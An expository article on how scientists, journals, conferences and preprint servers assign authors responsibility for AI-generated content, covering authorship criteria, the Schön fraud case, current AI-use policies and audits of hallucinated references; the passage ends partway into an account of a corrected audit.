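# Author responsibility for AI-generated content in scientific papers

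## What did signing a scientific paper commit an author to before AI?

Author responsibility is the duty of everyone who signs a scientific paper to make sure its contents are sound and to answer for them afterwards. Since 2023, journals, conferences and preprint servers (public archives that post papers before peer review) have restated this duty for generative AI, software that produces text, images, code or other content on request. The duty is decades older, and scientists worked it out in disputes over fraud and lengthening author lists. The difficulty was nearly always in deciding what responsibility an author has for work that someone else did.

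### Credit and responsibility

A paper's byline, the list of names under its title, gives credit and assigns responsibility. Universities and funders look at publications when they hire, promote and award grants, so being listed helps a career considerably. The names also show readers who takes responsibility for the results. *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors* opens with both functions. It is guidance from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), a self-appointed group whose rules journals in many fields have adopted.

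Kiermer, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *Creating a responsible authorship culture in science*, call credit and accountability inseparable. A "gift" author, who is listed as a favour, takes credit for work they cannot answer for, while a "ghost" author, who is left off the byline, escapes questions they ought to face. A search in September 2024 found authorship guidelines on the websites of 145 US research universities, but only 61 of the 145 linked credit to accountability.

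Responsibility is harder to define than credit. In everyday speech it can mean simply causation, as when people say brake failure was responsible for a crash. The philosopher Robert Pennock, writing in American Scientist (2024), excludes that sense because a faulty tool can cause a mistake, but only people bear responsibility for it. Someone who signs a paper takes on three kinds of responsibility. The first is a duty of care before publication, as when a chemist recalculates the yields in a table before submitting the manuscript. The second is answerability after publication. If a reader asks why two patients are missing from the analysis, an author has to find out and reply. The third is liability to sanctions, as when a journal retracts a paper over faked images and everyone who signed it loses the publication. Editors usually call answerability and liability together accountability.

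An author can owe one of these without the others. Someone who made every reasonable check may still owe readers an explanation of an error without deserving punishment for it. Much of the disagreement about co-authors arises because people mean different parts of responsibility when they say "responsible".

### The ICMJE criteria

ICMJE first set out criteria for authorship in 1985. Two American medical researchers, John Darsee and Robert Slutsky, had published many fraudulent papers, and giving authorship to colleagues had made this easier. Leash recounts in *Is It Time for a New Approach to Authorship?* (1997) that some of those colleagues took credit for the papers, then disowned them when the work was questioned. An early version of the criteria, given in The Scientist's *Co-Author Responsibility Issue Under Study*, defined authors as scientists who had planned the work or interpreted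 its evidence, had written the paper or helped to revise it, and had approved the final text.

By 1993 the committee also expected each author to have participated enough "to take public responsibility for the content", meaning all of it. Smith (2020), a former BMJ editor who sat on the committee, explains this in *The Death of the Author and the Birth of the Contributor?*, a reprinted book chapter, with a story about a lead author who falls ill just before flying to Acapulco to present a study. Only those colleagues who could get on the plane that day, give the talk and answer all the questions counted as authors.

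Leash reports a 1994 survey in which first authors described what their co-authors had done on 184 papers. By their account, 26% of all the authors had made no substantial contribution to conceiving, designing, analysing, interpreting, writing or revising the work. First authors may understate their colleagues' contributions, but a smaller British survey found a share of about a third. In 1996 Raj Bhopal and colleagues interviewed academics at the medical school in Newcastle. Five of them knew ICMJE's criteria, according to Smith, and many thought that holding an author accountable for a whole study ignored how multidisciplinary research works. In 2000 ICMJE softened the rule, requiring authors to take public responsibility only for "appropriate portions of the content".

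In 2013 it went part of the way back. Since then ICMJE has recommended that an author meet all four of these conditions:

1. He or she contributed substantially to the idea or design of the work, or to gathering, analysing or interpreting its data.
2. He or she drafted the paper or reviewed it critically for its intellectual content.
3. He or she approved the final version.
4. He or she agreed to be accountable for all aspects of the work, which means making sure that someone investigates and resolves any question about the accuracy or integrity of any part.

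The accountability condition was the new one. ICMJE (2013) explained that authors facing misconduct inquiries had denied responsibility by saying they "didn't participate in that part of the study" and pointing to someone else. The committee wanted to prevent this. Anyone who accepts authorship now accepts responsibility for any problem with the paper.

Under ICMJE's condition, each author must answer for the whole paper but need not check all of it. ICMJE's example is a clinician who helps to design a study and cares for its patients. The clinician should have full confidence in the colleagues who did the biostatistics and isn't expected to rerun their analysis, but must agree, as a condition of signing, to see that any later question about it gets resolved. An author's duty of care over other people's parts is limited to knowing who did what and avoiding collaborators whose work raises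 doubts. The condition contains nothing about who deserves punishment. *Transparency in authors' contributions and responsibilities to promote integrity in scientific publication* (McNutt, Bradford and colleagues, 2018) offered journals outside medicine a generalised version, which makes authors personally accountable for their own contributions and obliges them to see that questions about every other part are resolved.

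### Joint and divided responsibility

ICMJE's wording is a compromise between joint responsibility, where every co-author answers for the whole paper, and divided responsibility, where each answers for their own part. The Deutsche Forschungsgemeinschaft, Germany's main research funder, held that authors are "always jointly responsible" for the content. The US National Academy of Sciences made joint responsibility the default but let authors divide it explicitly in the paper. The Singapore Statement, from the 2010 World Conference on Research Integrity, leans towards divided responsibility and calls on researchers to take responsibility for "their contributions".

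One objection to the joint rule is that people collaborate because they cannot do each other's work. Drummond Rennie, a deputy editor of the medical journal JAMA, thought it "delusional and dangerous" to make authors answer for work they had handed to someone else because they lacked the skill to do it. *Scientific misconduct and accountability in teams*, which quotes him, adds that it seems unjust to hold the person who wrote the literature review responsible for data manipulation in a laboratory, and that the prospect discourages collaboration. Helgesson and Eriksson (2017), in *Responsibility for scientific misconduct in collaborative papers*, go further and deny that even one particular author must always be morally responsible for everything in a fraudulent paper. They would rather specify which tasks go with each role and which events call for action. These objections are strong against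 shared blame but weaker against shared answerability, because the writer of the literature review, though blameless, can still ask the laboratory for the data.

Dividing responsibility among authors also creates a problem, because when a paper is dishonest, each author may be able to vouch for an honest part, leaving nobody to answer for the rest.

In 1997 Rennie, Veronica Yank and Linda Emanuel proposed in JAMA that papers drop the word "author". Everyone who had added usefully to the work would be listed as a contributor, with a description of what they had done. At least one contributor would also be a guarantor, who would organise, oversee and double-check the project, vouch for the integrity of the whole paper, and be ready to account for all of it before and after publication. Rennie had tried out the idea at a conference in Nottingham the year before, where, Leash notes, he stressed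 that the other contributors should also try to verify the entire work.

The BMJ adopted contributors and guarantors that September, but Smith (1997), in *Authorship is dying*, doubted that one person could double-check a study combining molecular biology, statistics and economics. He suggested that the guarantor might instead be like a government minister, who answers for a department without having done its work. This role is much less demanding than the one Rennie and his co-authors had in mind, because a minister concentrates on hiring good people and building good systems, and leaves the checking to them. The Lancet adopted contributor lists but not guarantors. Such lists have since become common, often using CRediT, a standard set of 14 contributor roles, but they have not replaced authorship. The BMJ kept the byline throughout Smith's time as editor.

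### The Schön case

Physicists faced the question later, and abruptly. Jan Hendrik Schön, a researcher at Bell Labs, had reported a remarkable number of breakthroughs in condensed-matter physics and electronics. In spring 2002, outsiders noticed that some of his figures looked too much alike, and Bell Labs appointed a five-member committee to investigate. Beasley, Datta and colleagues (2002), in *Report of the Investigation Committee on the Possibility of Scientific Misconduct*, examined 24 allegations and found misconduct in 16. Schön had reused all or part of some curves to represent different materials, and had passed off mathematical functions as measurements. He had deleted virtually all of his raw data, and no working devices remained for repeating the experiments.

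Others supplied starting materials, but Schön built the devices, took the measurements and processed the data himself, with minor exceptions. Although the challenged papers had 20 co-authors between them, none had witnessed any of the most significant physical results.

The committee cleared all 20 co-authors of misconduct. It then asked separately whether they had exercised "appropriate professional responsibility", given that they had implicitly endorsed the work by signing it. It found no accepted standard to judge them by. "It's not something that the community has thought through," Malcolm Beasley, the chair, said in a CBS News report. The committee therefore drew up its own working principles. It declined to hold each co-author responsible for an entire joint project, and weighed each person's expertise, seniority and part in the work. By that measure, the co-authors had "in the main"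 met their responsibilities. The committee felt unqualified to decide one person's case. *Co-authors should play greater role in ensuring validity of research* (Farrar, 2002) identified that person as Bertram Batlogg, one of the three principal co-authors.

Schön received the formal sanctions. Bell Labs dismissed him at once and the University of Konstanz revoked his doctorate in 2004, according to EBSCO. Journals retracted his papers in batches, including eight in Science and seven in Nature.

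Brinkman, then president of the American Physical Society (APS), thought joint responsibility was unworkable because a co-author may have supplied only crystals. He thought apportioned responsibility was unworkable too, and knew of no journal that practised it. At minimum, he thought, a senior author must always take responsibility. That November, APS adopted its *Supplementary Guidelines on Responsibilities of Coauthors and Collaborators* (2002), which made responsibility depend on each co-author's role. Co-authors who vouch for the critical data, carry out the analysis, write the manuscript, present the main findings or lead junior colleagues are responsible for the entire paper. This includes a group leader who never asks to see a device working. Those who make a limited contribution, such as supplying crystals, are responsible for that contribution and perhaps for little else. Every collaboration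 should have a process for checking its results, and every co-author should know what the process is.

### Content that the authors did not produce

All of these rules cover work that the signatories did not do themselves. For example, the APS rule makes someone who leads junior colleagues responsible for the whole report, so a professor who signs a paper built on a student's analysis is responsible for the student's numbers too.

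Drug companies and others employ professional medical writers to draft papers from researchers' results. ICMJE does not count writing assistance alone as authorship, so the people in the byline answer for prose that someone else wrote. Smith sees nothing wrong with this as long as the paper declares it, and considers a hired writer much like a hired statistician. But Smith says the contributors, and above all the guarantor, must approve every word, because they are "signing a cheque". Others would ban professional writers because, they argue, writing generates ideas and introduces bias. *Authors, Ghosts, Damned Lies, and Statisticians*, a 2007 article in PLOS Medicine, grants that drafting may always involve some interpretation, and treats as unresolved whether such writers are authors. The two sides disagree about who else belongs in the byline, but neither excuses the people already in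 it from responsibility.

The same issue arises when an error comes from software rather than another person. An obscure incompatibility between the Mac and PC versions of Microsoft Excel kept some cells from showing up in searches, which corrupted the results of Pennock's research team until they traced the cause. If the error had been published, the researchers would have had to answer for it. Pennock also compares signing a paper to endorsing a cheque, and reads more into the signature than ICMJE does. Pennock writes in American Scientist that the signatory affirms having checked and double-checked the protocols, data, calculations and results.

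An author can ask a student or a medical writer how they produced a number or a sentence, and can hold them to the answer. Authors can't do this with a spreadsheet, so they have to do all the checking themselves.

### Large language models and invented references

A large language model (LLM), the kind of generative AI that produces text, can do the medical writer's job but, like the spreadsheet, can't be held responsible for the result. It is a neural network, a program with a vast number of adjustable numerical weights. Developers train it on enormous quantities of text, adjusting the weights so that it gets better at predicting the next words. Given a request, it builds a reply piece by piece from such predictions, and no step in this process checks the reply against the facts.

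References show the weakness well because they have a regular form: surnames, a year, a title, a journal and page numbers. An LLM can fill each slot with something likely, such as a researcher who works in the field and a journal that publishes on the subject, and still produce a hallucinated reference, one that matches no existing work. It looks just like a real reference, and the model may use it to support a false statement. Systems that search a database while composing a reply can retrieve genuine records, but an author still has to open the work to check whether it supports the sentence.

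ICMJE now does not allow chatbots to be listed as authors and leaves humans responsible for what the tools produce, but physicists already had a rule that bears on invented references. In April 2004, the APS council made authors responsible for surveying prior work in their area and citing what is relevant. An author who draws the reference list from such a survey has no reason to cite a paper that does not exist.

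## What do journals, preprint servers and conferences now say about AI-generated content?

Most of today's rules on AI-generated content go back to early 2023. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, and several journals soon published papers that listed it as an author, according to Times Higher Education's *First AI ethics policy unveiled by Cambridge University Press* (2023). Editors quickly agreed that a program could not be an author, but disagreed about whether papers could include text it generated.

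### The first rules

Science took the strictest position. Its editorial *ChatGPT is fun, but not an author* (26 January 2023) barred authors from using text, figures, images or graphics produced by AI tools. Doing so would be scientific misconduct "no different from altered images or plagiarism of existing works". The ban did not cover datasets that researchers deliberately generate with AI. *ChatGPT can’t be an author, scientific journal editors and publishers say*, in Becker's Hospital Review, compared this with the milder positions Springer Nature and Elsevier announced the same week. The two companies, which together publish more than 5,000 journals, also refused to accept ChatGPT as an author, but they let researchers use it to prepare papers.

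The editors gave similar reasons for refusing to accept AI systems as authors. *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (Xexéo, 2026) summarises the reasons given in the Nature and Science editorials: an AI system can't take responsibility for scientific claims, approve a final version or be accountable for errors. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals, took the same position. The leaders of arXiv, quoted in infoDOCKET's *AI* (2023), added that a program can't agree to the server's terms and conditions. ICMJE's criteria already required authors to approve the final text and be accountable for the work, so editors could reject ChatGPT as an author without a new definition of authorship.

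Whether to allow AI-written text was a harder question, because no existing rule settled it. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) prohibited such text for 2023 unless it was part of a paper's experiments. The Decoder reported that the program chairs were worried about plagiarism and about whether the output belonged to the user, the model's developer or the people whose writing was in the training data.

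Such bans have mostly been replaced by permission with conditions. ICML now allows authors to write with LLMs. FAccT, a computing conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, prohibited LLM-generated text for its 2026 meeting but will accept it in 2027. *Preparing for FAccT 2027* (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, 2026) requires authors to disclose the use appropriately and states that they "remain fully responsible for the work". NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, keeps a partial ban in its track for position papers, which argue for a view. Humans must substantially write these papers themselves and may use AI only for copy-editing and similarly peripheral changes to the main text. Authors must state how they used AI and attest that they kept to this limit.

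The rule about author responsibility becomes more important when a journal lifts its ban on AI text. Under a ban, an author who includes AI text has broken a rule even if every sentence is true, but once the journal permits it, the content must be sound and the author must have disclosed the use.

### arXiv's policy, clause by clause

arXiv, a preprint server for physics, mathematics, computer science and several other fields, had its policy in place by the start of February 2023. The policy has three clauses.

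The first is about disclosure. arXiv already required authors to report significant use of sophisticated tools, such as instruments and software. It now includes text-to-text generative AI among those tools and leaves the manner of reporting to each subject's standards for describing methods. A physicist would therefore report an LLM much as they would a spectrometer or a simulation package. arXiv's reason is that such tools can produce misleading results as well as useful ones, so readers judging the work need to know which tools the author used. It does not define "significant" or prescribe wording for the disclosure.

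In the second clause, arXiv reminds colleagues that by signing a paper "they each individually take full responsibility for all its contents", however those contents came about. Authors are responsible for any inappropriate language, plagiarism, bias, errors, mistakes, incorrect references or misleading content that an AI tool generates and that ends up in their paper. This list concerns text, but "all its contents" also includes code, figures and proofs.

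"Remind" implies that authors always had this duty, but arXiv's wording is stricter than most of the older rules. ICMJE lets co-authors rely on colleagues they trust, and someone who only supplied crystals has few responsibilities under the APS guidelines. On arXiv, that person takes full responsibility for an introduction that a co-author generated with an LLM. The clause does not distinguish between having to help answer questions about the introduction, which is reasonable, and sharing the punishment, which is much harsher. According to 404 Media, arXiv's computer science chair, Thomas Dietterich, has since quoted the clause to justify the one-year bans he announced.

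The third clause has authors report an AI tool under the first clause rather than list it in the byline. Authors take on the responsibility by putting their names to the paper, and they don't sign a separate statement about AI.

### Medical journals and large publishers

ICMJE added a section on AI, Section V, to its recommendations in January 2026. The section expands ICMJE's earlier guidance (ICMJE, 2026) and has separate parts for authors, reviewers and editors. It repeats some advice from elsewhere in the document because, according to ICMJE's annotated edition, some readers consult only the sections they need.

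ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors* bars chatbots from authorship because they cannot be responsible for the accuracy, integrity and originality of a work, and concludes that humans are responsible for any submitted material that involved AI. Authors should carefully review and edit what the tools produce. They should be able to assert that the paper contains no plagiarism, including in AI-generated text and images, and they must attribute all quoted material with full citations. They may not cite AI-generated material as a primary source. Journals should ask at submission whether the authors used AI, and authors who did should describe how in both the cover letter and the paper. Failure to disclose can count as misconduct in some circumstances.

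ICMJE tells authors that they are responsible but, unlike the two largest publishers named above, does not give them a statement to sign. Springer Nature's *AI Guidance for Researchers, Editors and Reviewers* requires authors who have used generative AI to put an AI Use Declaration at the end of the paper. In it, they confirm that they take full accountability for their work, disclose any use of AI to prepare the manuscript, and direct readers to the Methods section for any use of AI in the research itself.

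The same guidance sorts uses by risk into green, amber and red. Polishing language is green. Drafting explanatory summaries, cleaning data and suggesting statistical tests are amber, so authors may use AI for them if they verify the output, keep control and disclose the use. Red uses include fabricating citations and presenting AI-generated hypotheses or conclusions as human ones. Authors may be unsure whether they must disclose language polishing, because the green category says disclosure "enhances trust", which makes it sound optional, while another part of the guidance asks authors to declare AI-assisted copy-editing.

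Elsevier's *Generative AI policies for journals*, updated in August 2026, recommends a template in which authors name the tool, give their reason for using it, and state that they reviewed and edited the content as needed and take "full responsibility for the content of the published article". Authors must check every source an AI tool supplies, and a fabricated reference may prevent acceptance. They should also keep a record of their AI use, such as saved prompts, outputs and tracked changes, since an editor may ask to see it. Someone who knows both languages and the science should check any AI translation.

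Elsevier authors take on full responsibility in the declaration. Elsevier's general authorship rule is narrower. It uses ICMJE's older condition, under which each co-author must make sure that questions about the work are resolved. The policy does not explain how the two fit together.

Rules are still changing. *Updated PLOS Medicine policies on the use of artificial intelligence* (Routledge, 2026) introduced another revision on 2 December 2026, covering AI use and disclosure in papers submitted to that journal.

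### Machine-learning conferences

Computer scientists publish much of their work at conferences, whose program chairs rewrite the rules every year. Three of the largest machine learning conferences agree on author responsibility for AI-generated content but differ widely on disclosure.

ICML 2026 told authors that they "must take full responsibility for all content in their paper", including AI-generated content that could be seen as plagiarism or misconduct. It encouraged but did not require them to explain any notable use of AI in their research methods.

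NeurIPS requires main-track authors to describe an LLM or AI agent in their account of the experiments if it was an important, original or non-standard part of the method. NeurIPS (2026) gives the example of a paper about using an LLM to guide a search. Authors don't have to mention spelling and grammar tools, editing help or basic coding help. The guidelines for the evaluations and datasets track repeat these exemptions and add that authors remain fully responsible for text, figures and references. This includes verifying citations.

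The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) has the most detailed rules. For its 2026 meeting, the chairs required authors to disclose any use of LLMs. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers*, written for 2027, instead divides tasks into two lists. Authors must disclose using generative AI for tasks on the first list, which include formulating mathematical claims, helping to write proofs, refining hypotheses, designing experiments, implementing methods, interpreting results and translating. ICLR only recommends disclosure for tasks on the second list, such as drafting parts of the paper, editing code, finding literature and formatting references.

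ICLR authors make these disclosures in a mandatory section of the paper, which does not count towards the page limit, and repeat some of them in the submission form. The sample text includes "We take responsibility for the final content of this work". Authors may reword the sample, and ICLR suggests that they explain how they checked, for example that two authors tested the generated code. ICLR treats a substantial falsehood from an LLM as the authors' own breach of the code of ethics.

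### Public bodies and researchers' own declarations

The European Commission's *Living guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research* (2026) address universities and funders as well as researchers. The Commission first published them in 2024, and the fourth edition (October 2026) is the most extensive revision so far. It adds guidance on AI agents, systems that can carry out complex tasks with some autonomy. The Commission's announcement, *ERA Living Guidelines on the responsible use of Generative AI in research* (2026), says this was added because more autonomous tools make oversight and accountability more important.

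The guidelines are non-binding, and any specific legal or policy requirement takes precedence over them. The Commission describes its recommendations as "not new requirements" but a translation of existing expectations, much as arXiv presented its clause as a reminder. Under the guidelines, researchers remain ultimately responsible for scientific output, including content they produce with AI. Unlike the journals and conferences, the Commission also holds researchers' institutions accountable. This makes sense because the guidelines cover more than publishing, and a university can train its staff, buy secure tools and investigate complaints, which a journal cannot do for it.

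Brazil's national research council, CNPq, adopted an integrity policy in March 2026 that makes similar expectations binding for the research it funds. Xexéo reports that researchers must declare generative AI use at every phase of a project, naming the tool and its purpose, and may not submit AI output as human writing. They remain fully responsible for the final content, including any plagiarism or inaccuracy the tool introduced.

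Researchers have also written their own version of the principle. *Verona Declaration on the Use of Generative AI in Computing Research* (Zerbato, 2026) states that "Scientific responsibility remains human." Its signatories agree that researchers need to understand their own work well enough to defend their claims, weigh the evidence for them and explain how they reached them. This requires more than the publishers' rules about checking output, because an author could confirm that a reference exists or that a program runs without being able to explain the result.

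### Where the rules agree and differ

| Body | Who is responsible, and for what | How authors take this on | What they must disclose | What is exempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Each author individually, for all contents | By signing the paper | Significant use, following the field's standards for methods | Use that is not significant |
| ICMJE | Humans, for any submitted material that involved AI | ICMJE tells them of the rule | Use in producing the work, in the cover letter and the paper | No exemption named |
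| Springer Nature | Authors, for their work and their use of AI | They confirm it in an AI Use Declaration | Research use in Methods; writing and copy-editing in the declaration | No clear exemption for text |
| Elsevier | Authors, for the contents of their work | They confirm it in a declaration, with recommended wording | Research use in Methods; writing in the declaration; permitted AI images in captions too | Basic spelling, grammar and punctuation checks; assistive technology for disabled authors |
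| ICML, 2026 | Authors, for all content | ICML tells them of the rule | Nothing, though ICML encourages them to explain notable research use | Disclosure is voluntary |
| ICLR, 2027 | Authors, for the contents of their submissions | Sample text includes a statement, which they may reword | Listed research tasks, in a mandatory section and partly in the submission form | Listed writing, search and coding tasks, where disclosure is only recommended |
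| NeurIPS, 2026 | Authors, for all content, including references | NeurIPS tells them of the rule | Important, original or non-standard use in the method | Spelling, grammar, editing and basic coding help |
| European Commission | Researchers, for scientific output, along with their institutions | The Commission advises them of it | Other bodies' rules take precedence; the Commission calls disclosure necessary for trust | The guidelines are non-binding |

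All eight bodies hold humans responsible for a paper's content, with no exception for AI-generated material. The journals, publishers and conferences that address who can be listed as an author also exclude AI systems. Their other rules differ, so the same manuscript can comply with one venue's rules and break another's.

Copy-editing is the most common case. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) noted in its 2023 policy that predictive keyboards and language checkers had long helped people with the form of their writing, whereas people presented ChatGPT as handling content as well. Because an LLM can do both at once, editors have had to decide when help with wording should be disclosed. If a researcher asks an LLM to smooth the English in a finished paper, and it corrects the grammar and reorders some sentences, NeurIPS does not require disclosure. Elsevier does not require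 a declaration for the grammar corrections, but asks for one if the tool substantively changes the structure of sentences. Springer Nature asks researchers to declare copy-editing, and ICLR recommends mentioning it. ICLR would require disclosure if the researcher had used the LLM to translate the paper from Portuguese.

Publishers also have different rules for AI-generated images. Springer Nature generally refuses them, citing copyright law and publication ethics, and its ban covers scientific diagrams but not tables, flow charts or simple graphs. Elsevier's rules depend on the image's purpose. Authors may use AI to help make a schematic that explains an idea, or to plot data if the plot comes directly from the data by a reproducible method. They may not use it to create or alter a microscope image, an X-ray or any other primary record of what they observed. Zhang (2026) explains in *Updated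 generative AI policies for journals* that a conceptual diagram is not the same as an image that represents research evidence. A generated drawing of how a protein folds might therefore be acceptable at an Elsevier journal but not at a Springer Nature one, although both would reject a generated microscope image of the protein.

Policies also differ on where authors should disclose AI use. ICMJE asks for disclosure in both the cover letter and the paper, ICLR in a dedicated section and the submission form, and Elsevier in a declaration, the Methods section or an image caption, depending on the use. According to Xexéo, the IEEE, a professional society for engineers, asks for more detail in its guidance, including the name of the AI system, the sections that contain its output and the level of use.

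Oxford University Press surveyed more than 2,600 researchers and found that 74% were unclear about what AI use they should disclose (Heaton, 2026, *Supporting researchers to disclose AI use with confidence*).

### Responsibility and disclosure

An AI disclosure states which tools the authors used and for what, but it does not show that they have checked the results or could defend them. Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, therefore says that scientists whose AI systems carry out research steps on their own have a duty to oversee the systems carefully, disclose what the systems contributed, and answer questions about the research afterwards. In 2026, the ICLR chairs also treated disclosure and responsibility as separate policies, based on different parts of the conference's existing code of ethics.

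An author can meet the duty to disclose AI use but fail the duty to take care over the content. Suppose a biologist asks an LLM to write the background section of a paper, names the tool in Elsevier's template and submits without opening any of the references, two of which do not exist. The signed declaration makes this failure worse, because it states that the authors reviewed the content as needed.

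A colleague might use an LLM for the same job, read every cited paper, correct the model's errors and not tell the journal about any of it. The section is sound, and the colleague can answer for every sentence, but the paper breaks the disclosure rule. Under ICMJE's guidance, the failure to disclose could amount to misconduct even though no reader has found a false statement.

Disclosing the use of an AI tool doesn't transfer any responsibility to the tool. The contributor lists that many journals print also describe who did which part of the work, but they can divide responsibility, because a reader who learns that a particular co-author ran the statistics can question that person. When a disclosure says that an LLM wrote the statistics code, readers' questions still go to the people in the byline. Springer Nature calls human accountability "non-transferable" for this reason.

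Authors are also responsible for errors from even minor uses of AI, while disclosure rules nearly always exempt some minor uses. For example, an LLM that only reformats a reference list can replace a real title with an invented one. ICLR only recommends that authors disclose reformatting, while Elsevier requires them to declare the use of generative AI to edit references, but both hold authors responsible for the invented title. Authors are likewise responsible if a grammar tool drops the word "not" from a sentence about side effects, even at journals that don't require them to disclose grammar checks.

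The publishers' templates blur this difference by placing the responsibility statement inside the AI declaration. An Elsevier author who used no AI has no reason to fill in the template, and one who hides the use of AI won't fill it in either, so neither signs the statement. Both are still fully responsible under the general rules of authorship. arXiv avoids this problem because its clause applies to everyone who signs a paper.

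The Oxford survey suggests that researchers find checking AI output more natural than disclosing its use. Heaton reports that 80% said they always cross-check AI output for reliability, but only 36% keep a record of their AI use. Without a record, it is difficult to describe that use accurately months later. People may well overstate how carefully they check. Still, one respondent, unsure what to disclose, described making AI use undetectable, and this person may have checked every word while failing to disclose.

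## How often do authors sign AI-generated content they have not checked?

Most researchers in the Oxford survey said they always check AI output, but this is hard to verify because a paper seldom shows whether its authors did. A false sentence written by an LLM looks much like one written by a person. Invented references are easier to identify, because anyone who looks for the cited work will find that it doesn't exist. An invented reference in a published paper is therefore good evidence that none of its authors looked for the work.

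Invented references are also useful to computer scientists who study LLMs, because they are common and easy to recognise. *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (2023) treats them as a "model organism" for research on hallucination, much as geneticists use fruit flies.

Authors who check their references can still miss one that a chatbot invented, so a hallucinated reference doesn't prove that nobody checked. Maxim Topaz, who studies AI in health care at Columbia University, told China's National Business Daily in 2026 about using a chatbot to polish a commentary for a journal. Topaz knew that chatbots invent references and made a point of checking them all. The journal's editor then queried one, and it turned out that the chatbot had invented and inserted it.

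### Audits of millions of papers

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest audit so far, covering 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from January 2020 to August 2025. The papers came from arXiv, bioRxiv (biology preprints), SSRN (preprints in the social sciences, law and humanities) and a 10% sample of PubMed Central (a free archive of biomedical papers).

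They checked only whether a work with each reference's title exists. A program extracted the title and looked for close matches in an index built from two scholarly databases, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. This matched 95.1% of the references. Many of the rest were news articles and other non-academic sources, or had badly extracted titles. An LLM removed the non-academic items and tidied the titles, which left 1.54% unmatched. The team looked these up in Google Scholar and accepted a reference if there was a clear record of the work, or if several papers cited something with the same title.

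Some of the remaining references had garbled titles or were to real works that no database lists. Papers written before ChatGPT also contain such references, and the share of these references stayed fairly stable until late 2022. Zhao and colleagues used that share as a baseline for ordinary error and counted only the excess. For example, if 1.0% of references had been unmatched in 2021 and 1.4% in 2025, they would attribute the extra 0.4 percentage points to LLMs, without claiming to know which references were hallucinated.

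By August 2025 the excess had reached 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN. If the trend continued to the end of the year, these four collections gained 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025. Zhao and colleagues consider this a lower bound because their test misses references that have a real title but invented authors. The estimate assumes that ordinary errors did not become more common after 2022. But arXiv subfields whose abstracts show more signs of LLM writing also have more excess references (a correlation of 0.44), and the same pattern holds for individual papers. This pattern would be unlikely if the databases had simply got worse.

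Topaz's own experience with the chatbot led to a second large audit, published in The Lancet in May 2026. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes the method. Topaz's team examined about 2.5 million open-access papers added to PubMed Central between January 2023 and February 2026. For each reference with an identifier, such as a DOI (the permanent code that publishers assign to a paper), software retrieved the identifier's record and compared it with the citation. It filtered out harmless mismatches and searched for the remaining works in four databases. The team classed a reference as fabricated if the work was in none of them, and as an ordinary error if the work existed but the identifier belonged to something else.

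Of 97.1 million references checked this way, 4,046 were fabricated, across 2,810 papers. In 2023, about one paper in 2,828 contained at least one fabricated reference. The rate rose to one paper in 458 for 2025, and among papers added in early 2026, up to the third week of February, it was one in 277. The system's precision was 91%, so about one in eleven references it labelled as fabricated probably exists.

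The two audits give very different estimates of how common the problem is. Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 hallucinated references in PubMed Central for August 2025 alone, twice what Topaz's team found in just over three years. Their 2025 rate per reference for biomedical papers is roughly twenty times as high. Part of the gap must come from the 28 million or so references that Topaz's team left out because they had no identifier. Fabricated references may well be more common among those, since an invented work has no record for an identifier to point to. Practical Neurology also notes that the team estimated precision but not recall, the share of all fabricated references that their system caught. Zhao and colleagues count every unmatched title above the baseline, including any real work that the databases missed for some new reason. Topaz's count in The Lancet is best read as a minimum,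 and the larger estimate as a rough total. Both rise steeply from mid-2024, about when papers written with the first popular chatbots would have started to reach print.

### Computer science conferences

Audits of conferences cover far fewer papers, so people can check the suspicious references by hand. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined all 17,842 papers from the 2024 and 2025 meetings of ACL and two related language-technology conferences, NAACL and EMNLP. From about 742,000 references, they kept those that mentioned arXiv or an ACL venue, because both have good databases, and flagged any whose title had no close match. This left 4,104 suspicious references in 2,950 papers. They then searched for each work by hand, and counted a reference as hallucinated if they found no such paper, or found a similar one but at least two main details, such as the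 authors and the venue, matched no reliable source.

Hallucinated references were confirmed in 295 papers, 20 from 2024 and 275 from 2025. At EMNLP 2025, 3.7% of papers had at least one. Nine in ten of the papers the software flagged were false alarms, mostly because of badly scanned text or imperfect title matching. Only about 5% of the papers with a single suspicious reference had a hallucinated one, compared with three quarters of those with four or more.

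GPTZero, which makes AI-detection software, reported 100 hallucinated citations in papers accepted by NeurIPS in 2025. Three to five experts had reviewed each accepted paper. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026), which analyses these cases, counts at least 53 affected papers, about 1% of the 5,290 accepted. Samar Ansari, its author, finds this especially worrying because people who write and review for NeurIPS are experts in the systems that hallucinate.

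Other counts from computer science range from under 1% to 6% of papers, partly because their definitions differ. *GhostCite* (2026) gives 1.51% for NeurIPS and 0.93% for ICML, but it covers 2020 to 2025 and includes both real works cited with wrong details and untraceable works, some of which may be internal or restricted documents. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026) compares the 2021 and 2025 proceedings of four venues and reports at least one non-existent work in every 2025 volume, with up to 6% of papers affected at some venues. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing-education papers, uses a stricter definition, under which a reference with missing authors counts as hallucinated only if some of the information it does give is provably false.

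### The audit that fell from 17% to 0.14%

In January 2026 H. Kemal İlter, an information systems researcher in Turkey, posted an arXiv preprint auditing 50 survey papers about LLMs. Software extracted the references from the PDFs and searched for each cited work. It could not find 17.0% of them, which İlter took as evidence that invented details had become endemic. İlter also projected how such errors would build up as later surveys copied earlier ones.

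Then a reader, Rafał Wrona, asked how the 17.0% fitted with the paper's breakdown of the failures. İlter rechecked the data, found that the result did not hold, and replaced the preprint in November. The new version, *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026), explains what went wrong.

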